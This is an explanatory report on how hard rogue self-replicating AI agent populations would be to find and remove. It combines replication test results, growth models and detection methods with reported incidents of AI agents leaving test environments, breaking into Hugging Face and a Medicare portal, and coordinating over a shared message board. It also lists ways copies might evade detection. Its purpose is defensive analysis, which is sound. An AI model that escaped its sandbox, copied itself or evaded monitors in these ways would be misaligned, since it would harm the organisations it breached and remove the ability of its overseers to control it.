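# How hard rogue AI populations would be to eradicate

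## What a rogue AI population is and what removing it would involve

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run and copy themselves with no human in control of them. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer, such as opening files, running commands, visiting websites and sending messages. Each running instance of a rogue agent is called a copy. The worry is that copies might spread across the internet, pay for or steal the machines they need, and survive attempts to shut them down. Nobody has reported such a population so far. Whether people could eradicate one depends a good deal on what the copies run on, and also on what counts as eradication.

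The definition depends on whether some person can still stop the agents with a command, whatever their motives. Many people dislike the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to it as an anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. Similarly, Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents in this year's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do", in test environments with very lax security. He may well be right, but this changes little for removal, because an agent that keeps copying itself after a careless instruction is as hard to switch off as one with aims of its own. A criminal's botnet (a network of hijacked devices run for someone other than their owners) would therefore meet the definition only if the criminal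 lost control of agents that kept spreading.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced a related term, "rogue deployment", to classify possible AI disasters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses it for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can run inside the data centre of the company that built the model and doesn't have to copy itself, but a rogue population could start from one.

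### What the copies run on

The strongest models mostly stay on the servers of the companies that made them. Customers use such a model through an API, which takes a request and returns the model's answer. An agent built this way is a small program on an ordinary computer that sends requests to the company and acts on the replies. The program is easy to copy, but every copy depends on the same company. That makes the company a chokepoint, where a few people can cut off many copies. However many copies there are, they all stop working if the company can tell their requests from the rest and refuses them.

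An agent that holds its own weights does not have that dependence. Weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a model, and anyone with the file can run the model without its maker's permission. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of other models would have to leak or be stolen, and Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, require two people to approve access to theirs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). For now, a population that carries its own weights would therefore most likely run on an open-weight model rather than the best model in existence.

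Those weights still need compute, meaning processors, memory and power, which can be rented cheaply. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a machine at $1–2 an hour for a capable small model and $5–8 for a larger one. Running a single copy of the small model would therefore cost roughly $24–48 a day. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, told ABC News that once an agent runs on outside hardware "there's no one to turn you off". That is true of the model's maker, but the firm renting out the machine can still shut it down if it knows that its customer is a rogue AI.

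The other way is to hijack machines that belong to someone else. The copy then pays no rent and needs no customer account, but it has to find a machine with a powerful enough graphics processor and room for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for the larger model in the tests by Air and colleagues. They note that few internet-facing servers have suitable processors today. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a laboratory prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, a virus that runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it infects. Smaller models would run on more machines, which is why Anthropic's controlled tests on cheap television boxes drew attention in October. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) covers those tests.

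The table sets out what a copy needs in each case and who could take it away.

| Need | Agents calling a company's API | Own weights on rented machines | Own weights on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | On the company's servers; the company can refuse service | A file the copy holds; nobody can recall it | A file the copy holds; nobody can recall it |
| Compute | The AI company, plus whoever hosts the small calling program | The hosting firm | The machine's owner |
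| Accounts | An API account or key; the AI company can cancel it | A customer account; the hosting firm can close it | None needed; owners can change any stolen passwords |
| Money | Usage fees, unless a stolen key passes the bill to a victim; payment firms can block them | Rent; payment firms, banks and currency exchanges can block it | Little or none; the victim pays for the power |
| Network access | A constant link to the AI company; either end can cut it | The hosting firm or its network supplier | The owner or the owner's internet provider |

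From the left column to the right, more and more people have to act to remove a population. One company can end a population that runs on its API. Ending one on rented machines requires action from every hosting firm that has a copy as a customer, and ending one on hijacked machines requires action from the owners, most of whom have no idea that anything is wrong. Populations also depend less on money towards the right, so freezing funds could do a lot against those in the middle column but almost nothing against those in the last. A population could span several columns, and it would then be as hard to remove as its hardest part.

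### What "removed" could mean

People use "eradication" to mean several different results. The most limited is ending a single copy, as when a hosting firm closes an account or an owner wipes a server. This does not affect the other copies. Air and colleagues found that each replica carried its full weights and had no outside dependencies once the transfer was complete, so there is no central machine whose loss would shut down the rest.

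A larger success would be to end every copy within reach, such as those at one hosting firm or in one country, and a still larger one would be to end every running copy anywhere. Even then, a saved machine image, a computer that was switched off, or a stored file with the agent's instructions could restart the population. Such a source is called a reservoir. Eradication means that no running copy or reservoir is left, so the effort can stop, whereas suppression keeps the numbers down only as long as someone keeps working at it.

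*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay by a participant in a scenario exercise in Washington, illustrates how a nearly complete removal can fail because of what remains. The players shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but it took them months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. They judged that they had lost. That judgment depended on what they believed a superhuman AI could do from a handful of machines, so the exercise is weak evidence about how likely such an outcome is.

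If the agents run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no authority could collect every copy of the weights, because they sit on public websites and a great many private disks. This does not make eradication impossible by definition, because the weights do nothing on their own. A working copy also needs a harness (the software that lets the model act on a computer) and a set of instructions. A stored model file becomes a reservoir only when a dormant program, or a person who wants the population back, stands ready to start it again with the same instructions. Defenders could in principle remove the dormant programs. Stopping people from launching a new population from the same public file is a separate and endless job, closer to policing than to eradication.

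### What tests have shown

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *RepliBench*, the first broad measurement of the abilities a model needs to replicate autonomously. It covers four: obtaining the model's weights, getting the model running on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. Researchers tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks, using simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency transfers well. All of them failed the know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity, and they struggled to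 set up lasting deployments.

AISI tested the parts of replication separately, so passing every test would not have proved that a model could do the whole. The tests were better suited to showing that models couldn't replicate, and in 2025 they did show that. Those results are now out of date. In later figures cited by Air and colleagues, AISI found that replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that no model spontaneously tried to replicate.

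In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second and install a complete working model there, all without help. They counted a run as a success when the new installation answered requests.

| Model | Weights it installed | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
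| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
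| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The most widely reported figure, a rise from 6% to 81% in under a year, is for Anthropic's Claude models, which were not copying themselves. Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The figure measures Claude's skill at this task, and Air and colleagues offer it as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage when they catch up. In the Qwen results, the model did copy itself. In a further trial, the smaller Qwen model started from a single instruction and spread through three more machines. After 2 hours 41 minutes it had copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the researchers stopped it.

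The test conditions favoured the agents. Each target had one deliberate flaw, none of the usual defences, and suitable processors. It also held login details in a place where real systems rarely keep them, and the agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle in practice, but they did not test this step. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving so much data across a monitored network would be conspicuous. Both objections are sound for mid-2026, but neither looks permanent, since capable models are getting smaller and suitable processors more common.

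Most of those obstacles are absent inside an AI company, because the hardware and the models are already there. METR studied that setting in its first Frontier Risk Report, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

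At Anthropic, "minimal" meant enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model, according to 80,000 Hours. The METR researcher who worked inside the company expected an agent taking harmful actions there to be caught within days or, at most, weeks. The agents made obvious mistakes and were poor at telling good strategies from bad. They also could not cover their own costs. In one test, a Claude model was given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in four runs. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. But the study rests on evidence from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

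### What has happened outside the laboratory

Some of the separate steps have since happened in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three real organisations during security tests, and that malware from one of them ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that both companies' models had relaxed safeguards and were trying to finish their assigned tests. Live Science reports that an experimental agent from researchers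 linked to Alibaba had earlier used computing power without permission to mine cryptocurrency.

The closest thing to a rogue population is a criminal AI agent that the security firm Symantec caught with a decoy AI server, as Poireault reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). The agent looks for other people's unprotected AI models and uses them to do its reasoning at the owners' expense. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including reinfecting machines it has lost. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 adds in *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026) that each successful break-in is meant to pay for the next and that the campaign was still going on in late October.

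On paper, that is most of a self-sustaining system, but it falls outside the definition because people launched it and profit from it, and because Symantec captured only its instructions. Symantec's decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so it is unknown how well the agent works or whether it would continue if its operators abandoned it. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three cases of hijacked model servers from March to May, which also had human operators behind them.

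No one has reported a rogue AI population that supports itself. Nor has anyone reported an agent that, other than in a test, copied its own model onto an outside machine and kept spreading from there. After the Palisade tests, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that nobody had done this in the wild with locally run models, as far as he knew. Later news has not overturned that. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (18 November 2026) still treats a takeover of the internet by rogue agents as a future threat.

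The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large rogue population than a small one. A large population would run up bills, generate traffic and harm people, so somebody would probably have noticed. A few copies with little activity might have gone unnoticed. ABC News reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away, which would put it between March and September 2027. Other experts in the same article call the idea far-fetched.

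## Growth rate against response time

A rogue AI population grows when its copies multiply faster than defenders remove them, and shrinks when removal is faster. Epidemiologists model infectious diseases this way, and computer scientists have done the same for malicious software since at least 1991. Nobody has seen a rogue AI population, so nobody can measure either rate. But we can calculate how fast defenders would need to be for any assumed growth rate, and past computer worms and recent AI incidents give some idea of how fast they actually are.

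### The basic model

Let N be the number of running copies. Each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and defenders remove each copy with a daily chance m. The population then gains bN copies a day and loses mN:

dN/dt = (b − m)N, which gives N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − m)t)

Here N₀ is the number of copies at the start and t is the time in days. A copy with a daily chance m of being removed lasts 1/m days on average. It makes b copies a day, so it makes an average of b/m copies in its lifetime, which is the reproduction number, R. The population grows if R is above 1, because copies more than replace themselves, and shrinks only if R is below 1.

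Growth is easier to picture as a doubling time. An unopposed population doubles every (ln 2)/b days, or about 0.693/b. Suppose it doubles every four days, an illustrative figure, though Anthropic has also put the likely doubling time in days. Then b = 0.693/4 = 0.173, so a copy makes one new copy every 5.8 days. Defenders therefore have to remove the average copy within 5.8 days of its start, or the population keeps growing however many copies they remove.

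That limit applies once removal has begun. Before then, nobody is removing anything, and a population that doubles every four days grows about 180-fold in 30 days.

| Doubling time | New copies per copy per day (b) | Longest average life of a copy if the population is to shrink | Growth during a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.693 | 1.4 days | 1 billion-fold |
| 4 days | 0.173 | 5.8 days | 180-fold |
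| 7 days | 0.099 | 10 days | 20-fold |
| 30 days | 0.023 | 43 days | 2-fold |

A population growing as fast as the one in the top row would run out of suitable machines well before the month was over, so the figure of one billion is not a forecast. The lower rows are more informative. Defenders have time for meetings and court orders if the population doubles once a month, but less than a week to remove each copy if it doubles every four days.

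Defenders also have to undo the growth that happened during the delay. If they then remove copies twice as fast as new ones appear, so that R is 0.5, the population in the example halves every four days and takes another 30 days to return to its starting size. In general, this return takes R/(1 − R) times as long as the delay. At R = 0.9 it takes nine times as long, or 270 days after a 30-day delay. If defenders push R only just below 1, the copies can therefore go on doing harm for most of a year.

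Size makes no difference to the outcome in this model. A million copies with an R of 0.5 shrink at the same percentage rate as ten copies, because the model assumes that defenders remove a fixed share of the population each day. This assumption is reasonable when one action reaches every copy, as when an AI company blocks all requests that match a pattern, but much less so when an investigator has to look into each case.

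### When size matters

A small population can die out by luck even if R is above 1. Its only copy may happen to sit on a server that somebody wipes the next morning. Let q be the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability m/(b + m), or copying, with probability b/(b + m). If it copies itself, two lines have to die out instead of one, so

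q = m/(b + m) + [b/(b + m)] · q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and m/b, where m/b equals 1/R. When R exceeds 1, the smaller solution, 1/R, applies. If there are N copies and their fates are independent, the chance that all their lines die out is (1/R)^N.

| R | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that ten copies' lines all die out | Copies at which the chance falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
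| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 49 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.002% | 5 |

A single escaped agent is far from certain to found a population, and several could fail before one succeeded. But at an R of 1.5, chance extinction becomes improbable with only a dozen copies, which would be very hard to notice. Beyond that point, defenders have to bring R below 1 themselves.

Size also matters if defenders can clear only a fixed number of copies a day, C, because they have a limited number of investigators. The population then changes by bN − C a day. Births and removals balance at N = C/b, but the balance is unstable. A smaller population shrinks to zero because defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, while a larger one grows by more each day.

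If investigators can remove 1,000 copies a day and the doubling time is the same four days, the tipping point is 1,000/0.173, or about 5,800 copies. A population of 5,000 is gone in 12 days, while a population of 7,000 grows to about 163,000 in four weeks. Starting two weeks earlier helps slightly more than hiring ten times as many investigators. The extra investigators raise the tipping point to 58,000 copies, but an unopposed population grows from 5,800 to 58,000 in only 13 days.

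Defenders are better off if only a limited number of machines, M, can run a copy. Copies find fewer free machines as the population grows, so births are bN(1 − N/M) a day instead of bN. Births peak at bM/4 a day, when half the machines are occupied. If C is greater than bM/4, removals exceed births at every possible population size, and the defenders win no matter how late they start.

With 100,000 suitable machines and a four-day doubling time, defenders need about 4,300 removals a day to eliminate a population of any size. With only 3,000 a day, they can eliminate a population of up to about 22,300 copies, but a larger one settles at about 77,700. The required capacity rises in proportion to the pool of suitable machines, so ten million machines would call for more than 430,000 removals a day. This makes the number of machines that can run a capable model one of the most important quantities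 in the problem. The calculation assumes that a cleaned machine goes straight back into the pool. If its owner fixes the weakness instead, the pool shrinks and so does the required capacity.

### How fast worms spread

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, are the closest thing yet to a test of these equations. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, with a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

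In *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 simulation study, Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how fast a defence would have to react to contain such worms. They used the limited-pool growth equation above to simulate a worm with Code Red's settings. Each infected machine tried 10 random internet addresses a second, and 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. At these settings, each infected machine initially infects another every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes.

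One simulated defence was a blacklist, which blocks traffic from each infected machine once somebody has identified it. It kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours if it reacted in under 20 minutes. This is equivalent to the condition that R must be below 1, because the defence had to cut off each machine before it infected another. With a slower reaction, the worm would eventually have reached every vulnerable machine.

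The other defence was a filter that recognised the worm's code and blocked it wherever it came from. It could take up to two hours to react, six times as long as the blacklist, and achieve the same result, because one filter rule stops all further spread, whereas a blacklist has to add each infected machine separately. A measure against rogue AI copies should likewise be able to start later and still work if it acts on something they all share rather than on each copy separately.

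Faster worms left much less time to respond. To limit infections to 10% for a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red, the blacklist had to react within 3 minutes and the filter within 18. For a worm a hundred times as aggressive, even the filter had to react within about 2 minutes.

These figures assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues also considered filters at only the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. The worm that was ten times as aggressive as Code Red still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the filters reacted. In the model, blocking most paths multiplies b by the small share left open, and if b is large enough, the product can still exceed m. Filters around the customers of half of all networks (more than 5,000 networks) did much worse than filters at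 the 100 providers, because so much traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

The real response to Code Red was far slower than this. Administrators blocked traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still had not fixed it after six weeks.

A rogue agent that carries its own weights can hardly spread as fast as Slammer, because model files are far larger than worms. In the Palisade trial, each step of the Qwen model's spread took a little under an hour, on prepared targets. That is only about three times as long as Code Red needed per infection, so finding machines would hold such an agent back more than copying would. The growth rate of a worm that searches at random is proportional to the share of addresses that belong to suitable hosts, so if those hosts are a thousand times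 rarer, the worm grows a thousand times more slowly at the same search speed. An agent could search more intelligently than at random, and it could also rent machines. A doubling time of days is plausible for now, but the mechanics of copying don't guarantee it.

### How long detection and removal have taken

The best-documented response to misbehaving AI agents followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the timeline to the minute. Its agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation, but they reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July and within 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of machines there. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the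 internet, and staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37.

On 27 June, before that alert, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, rebuilt it and changed the agents' access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way out. Some of the delay therefore arose because people had the evidence but did not recognise how serious it was, and faster detection alone would not have prevented that.

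OpenAI also took longer to finish the shutdown than to start it. By 23 July it believed that it had shut down everything using that family of models. It then found one more version running with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, three weeks after the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI ran all of this infrastructure itself and needed nobody else's permission to act. Defenders trying to remove copies from other people's machines would be unlikely to finish sooner.

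Hugging Face, the victim, responded more quickly and had cut the agents off by 13 July, about two days after they got in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses AI to sort real warnings from the daily noise. The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 logged events in hours, when this would usually have taken days. The break-in happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. But its quick response protected only Hugging Face. Agents kept running at OpenAI for almost another week and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

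The slowest case on record concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of a public inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

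Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2025 it detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which agents running on its Claude model did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Over roughly the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Break-ins by its models during security tests went unnoticed for much longer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic found them in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that the earliest dated from April.

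The table shows what such delays would cost against a population that doubled every four days.

| Case | Before detection | From detection to effective action | Growth over the whole period at a four-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours to begin stopping them, 10 days to stop the last | 38-fold |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 34 days until the agency confirmed the flaw | 4 million-fold |
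| Espionage campaign using Claude | Unknown | About 10 days | At least 6-fold |

None of these agents was multiplying across the internet, so the last column illustrates the effect of delay and does not describe near misses. The Medicare figure in particular is too pessimistic. That agent broke in, took some data and left, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept its access. A growing population would keep producing evidence, so somebody would probably notice before the eighty-eighth day.

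The delays should also shrink, because several of them had a simple cause, the lack of real-time monitoring. IST points out that it was missing in every incident it examined, including the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's test cases. OpenAI maintains that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the eleven and a half days would have been about two. But that kind of monitoring works on agents inside the company that runs them, and would not cover a population that had left with its own weights. For such a population the Medicare case may be a better guide, since the victim didn't know anything had happened until somebody wrote to tell them.

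### The weakest assumptions

The model treats copies as equal and independent, but real ones would be neither. Independence matters most for the extinction formula, which is accurate only if the copies have nothing important in common. At an R of 1.5, the formula gives a chance of about one in 600 million that 50 copies die out by luck. But suppose all the copies rent machines from the same firm, and there is a 30% chance that the firm notices and closes every account. The chance of extinction is then at least 30%, whether there are 50 copies or 5,000.

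In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that a large share of the agents, from two batches launched at different times, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. The investigators do not know why. The agents ran on shared infrastructure, and a single event there apparently stopped hundreds of agents that would otherwise have had to be removed separately. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that the agents could use.

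Connections between copies can also work against defenders. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, more than 50 of them within a few hours of the first message. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. After one agent reproduced a way into Hugging Face and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR concluded that the group reached several goals that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In a population that shares information like this, a defence that fails against one copy may soon fail against all of them. The removal rate m, which is constant in the model, would then fall across the whole population at once.

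Treating all copies as equally easy to remove causes a different mistake, because the average hides the ones that are hard to reach. Take 1,000 copies with a four-day doubling time. Defenders remove 900 of them after two days on average, while the other 100 run in places where removal takes 60 days. Assume each copy makes new copies in the same kind of place it runs in. The average removal rate is well above b, so R appears to be about 0.4, and the total does fall at first, to about 390 by the fifth day. But the hard-to-reach group has an R of about 10. By the twentieth day there are some 2,300 copies, nearly all of them in that group. A falling total is therefore weak evidence of success unless defenders know which copies they have been removing.

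The growth rate would not stay constant either. b would fall as copies used up the cheapest and least protected machines, and rise as models improved. Bigger populations are also easier to notice, so m may rise with size until the defenders reach their capacity. A population might avoid this by keeping its activity low. It would grow more slowly, but R would be no lower if defenders also found its copies more slowly. Fast growth is dangerous mainly because the population gets much larger if defenders delay, but a slow-growing population can survive just as well if they rarely find a copy.

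Averages also mislead because outbreaks vary widely. After four hours of simulated spread, the worm that Moore and colleagues modelled on Code Red had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. The runs differed only by chance in the first few infections. Moore and colleagues therefore judged defences by how well they did in 95 outbreaks out of 100, because a system built for the average outbreak would fail regularly. Defenders planning for a rogue AI population would need an even wider margin, since they would also be guessing at b and m. The equations also count only running copies and leave out reservoirs.

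## Finding the copies

Unless defenders can disable every copy at once, they have to find a copy before they can remove it. The removal rate in the equations above therefore depends largely on detection. Most copies would be hard to find because they would be hard to recognize. A hosting firm knows where each of its machines is and which customer is using it, but it doesn't know which of its many customers running language models is a rogue AI. The owner of a hijacked machine has access to the copy on it but isn't looking for it. Only copies on deliberately concealed hardware would be physically hidden.

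### What a copy gives away

Most of the things a copy needs leave a trace, and different organisations see each one.

| Trace | Who can see it | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a company's model | The AI company, which can read both the requests and the replies | A copy with its own weights makes no such requests |
| Processor use | The hosting firm, or the owner of a hijacked machine | It looks like any other customer running a language model |
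| Power draw | The electricity supplier and the data centre's operator | A single copy uses very little |
| Network traffic | Internet providers, hosting firms and the networks that a copy contacts | Encryption hides the content, leaving mainly volumes, times and destinations |
| Account behaviour | Email providers, marketplaces and other platforms | Many legitimate customers now use AI agents too |
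| Payments | Banks, payment firms and currency exchanges | Renting computers is an ordinary purchase |

The AI company is by far the best placed to see what its model is being used for. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that Anthropic could follow the espionage campaign of September 2025 because the attackers ran so much of it through Anthropic's model. In a later campaign against the Mexican government, attackers combined Claude with an OpenAI model, so neither company could see all of it.

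Power draw is nearly useless for finding single copies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, which are processors widely used for AI. Each therefore draws about one kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. Ten thousand copies running on one processor each would stand out if they shared a building, but not if they were spread over thousands of ordinary server rooms.

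The remaining traces are weak evidence individually but stronger when combined. A new customer who keeps a processor busy day and night is unremarkable. The same customer would be more suspicious if they had also opened dozens of email accounts that week and paid with money from a hacked wallet, but the hosting firm, the email provider and the currency exchange each know only one of these facts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange through which AI companies, cloud firms and others would pool such signals. They expect privacy law and weak incentives to limit what members share. Providers may also not want to look for these signals at all.

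### Matching signatures and watching behaviour

Security software has traditionally looked for signatures, which are fixed features of known malicious software, such as a particular sequence of bytes or the address of a server it contacts. The filter in the simulated worm outbreaks also looked for signatures.

Signatures work only if somebody has already seen the software and it looks the same the next time. An AI agent can write new commands for each job, so two copies may share few features that a signature could match. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an early example that Google documented in 2025, malware containing a prompt for an AI model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. They expect this kind of variation to become normal.

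The weights are a partial exception, since they are a very large file that copies have little reason to rewrite. But a match would show only that a machine runs a particular model, such as Qwen, which many legitimate machines also run. The combination of model, harness and instructions would be more distinctive. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) covers identifying the model and harness behind an attack. A reliable method could link break-ins at unconnected victims to one population, although other people might be using the same combination.

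Behavioural detection monitors what software does, so it can detect malicious code that defenders have not seen before. A monitoring system learns what is normal for a machine or network and raises an alert when something deviates, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them. Copying a model of many gigabytes onto a machine that has never held one would be an obvious deviation. This approach has worked well against human intruders who use only a system's own legitimate tools, because people fall into habits that defenders can learn.

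Agents may behave less predictably than people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect them to vary their methods, stay below the level of activity that triggers alerts and blend in with the AI agents that organisations use for their own IT work. This is mostly a forecast, since researchers have studied few real agent attacks. Security teams also already receive more alerts than they can review. One study the paper cites found that they receive an average of 4,484 a day and never look at 67% of them. In some organisations, 99% of alerts are false alarms. In some trials, AI tools have halved the number of alerts that people must review, but a more sensitive detector would add to the backlog.

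### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, avoids most false alarms. It is a server, file or password that looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so anyone who accesses it does so either by mistake or with bad intent. Symantec's decoy AI server, which caught the criminal agent described earlier, was a honeypot.

Palisade Research has run a decoy for AI agents since 2024. It looks like a poorly protected server that accepts remote logins. To distinguish AI agents from people and simple programs, it displays text with hidden instructions that a language model may follow but a simple program couldn't and a person would be unlikely to. It also measures how quickly the visitor replies, because language models answer much faster than people. Palisade counts a visitor that follows the instructions as a potential agent, and one that also replies at machine speed as a confirmed agent.

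| Date | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about three months, 2024 | 8,130,731 | 8 | – |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The 2024 figures come from Reworr (2024), *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the December figures from Palisade Research's dashboard of the same name, and the latest figures from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. By early 2026 there had been one potential agent for every 1.5 million attempts. Even that may overstate the number of separate attackers, because the 14 potential agents on the dashboard are 14 attempts from only seven internet addresses.

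These counts are good evidence that autonomous agents made up a tiny share of indiscriminate attacks up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about agents in general. The decoy resembles a low-value target, so an agent looking for powerful processors would have little reason to visit it. Newer models are also better at ignoring planted instructions, which might be why the count stopped at 14 while attempts rose by more than four million. Finally, the figures predate most of this year's incidents.

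Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest planting decoys where a self-sustaining agent would have to look for resources, including fake cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and clusters of AI processors. They think this could provide one of the few early warnings of a rogue population. An AI company could also plant files that look like model weights and raise an alarm if anything opens them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell whether an agent caught this way still has a human operator, though this matters more for classifying the problem than for removing the agent.

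Laboratory tests show that AI attackers fall for decoys. *Perry* (2025) put an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a test network with instructions to steal data. In each of three arrangements of decoys, the agent spent between 88% and 92% of its commands on them and stole the data in none of ten attempts. The share of commands spent on decoys is more convincing than the failure to steal data, because the agent succeeded in only two of ten attempts without decoys. Even if decoys made no difference, a comparison of ten runs with ten would give this result about a quarter of the time.

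Tracebit (2026), a security company that sells decoys, has since tested them against more capable models. It ran seven models in a test environment on Amazon's cloud. Four of them reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without decoys and in none of 40 with nine kinds of decoy in place. Across all seven, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, so at least one of the other three models still reached an objective in some runs with decoys. Tracebit has an interest in the result, and it stopped each run after two hours, while a rogue copy could take weeks.

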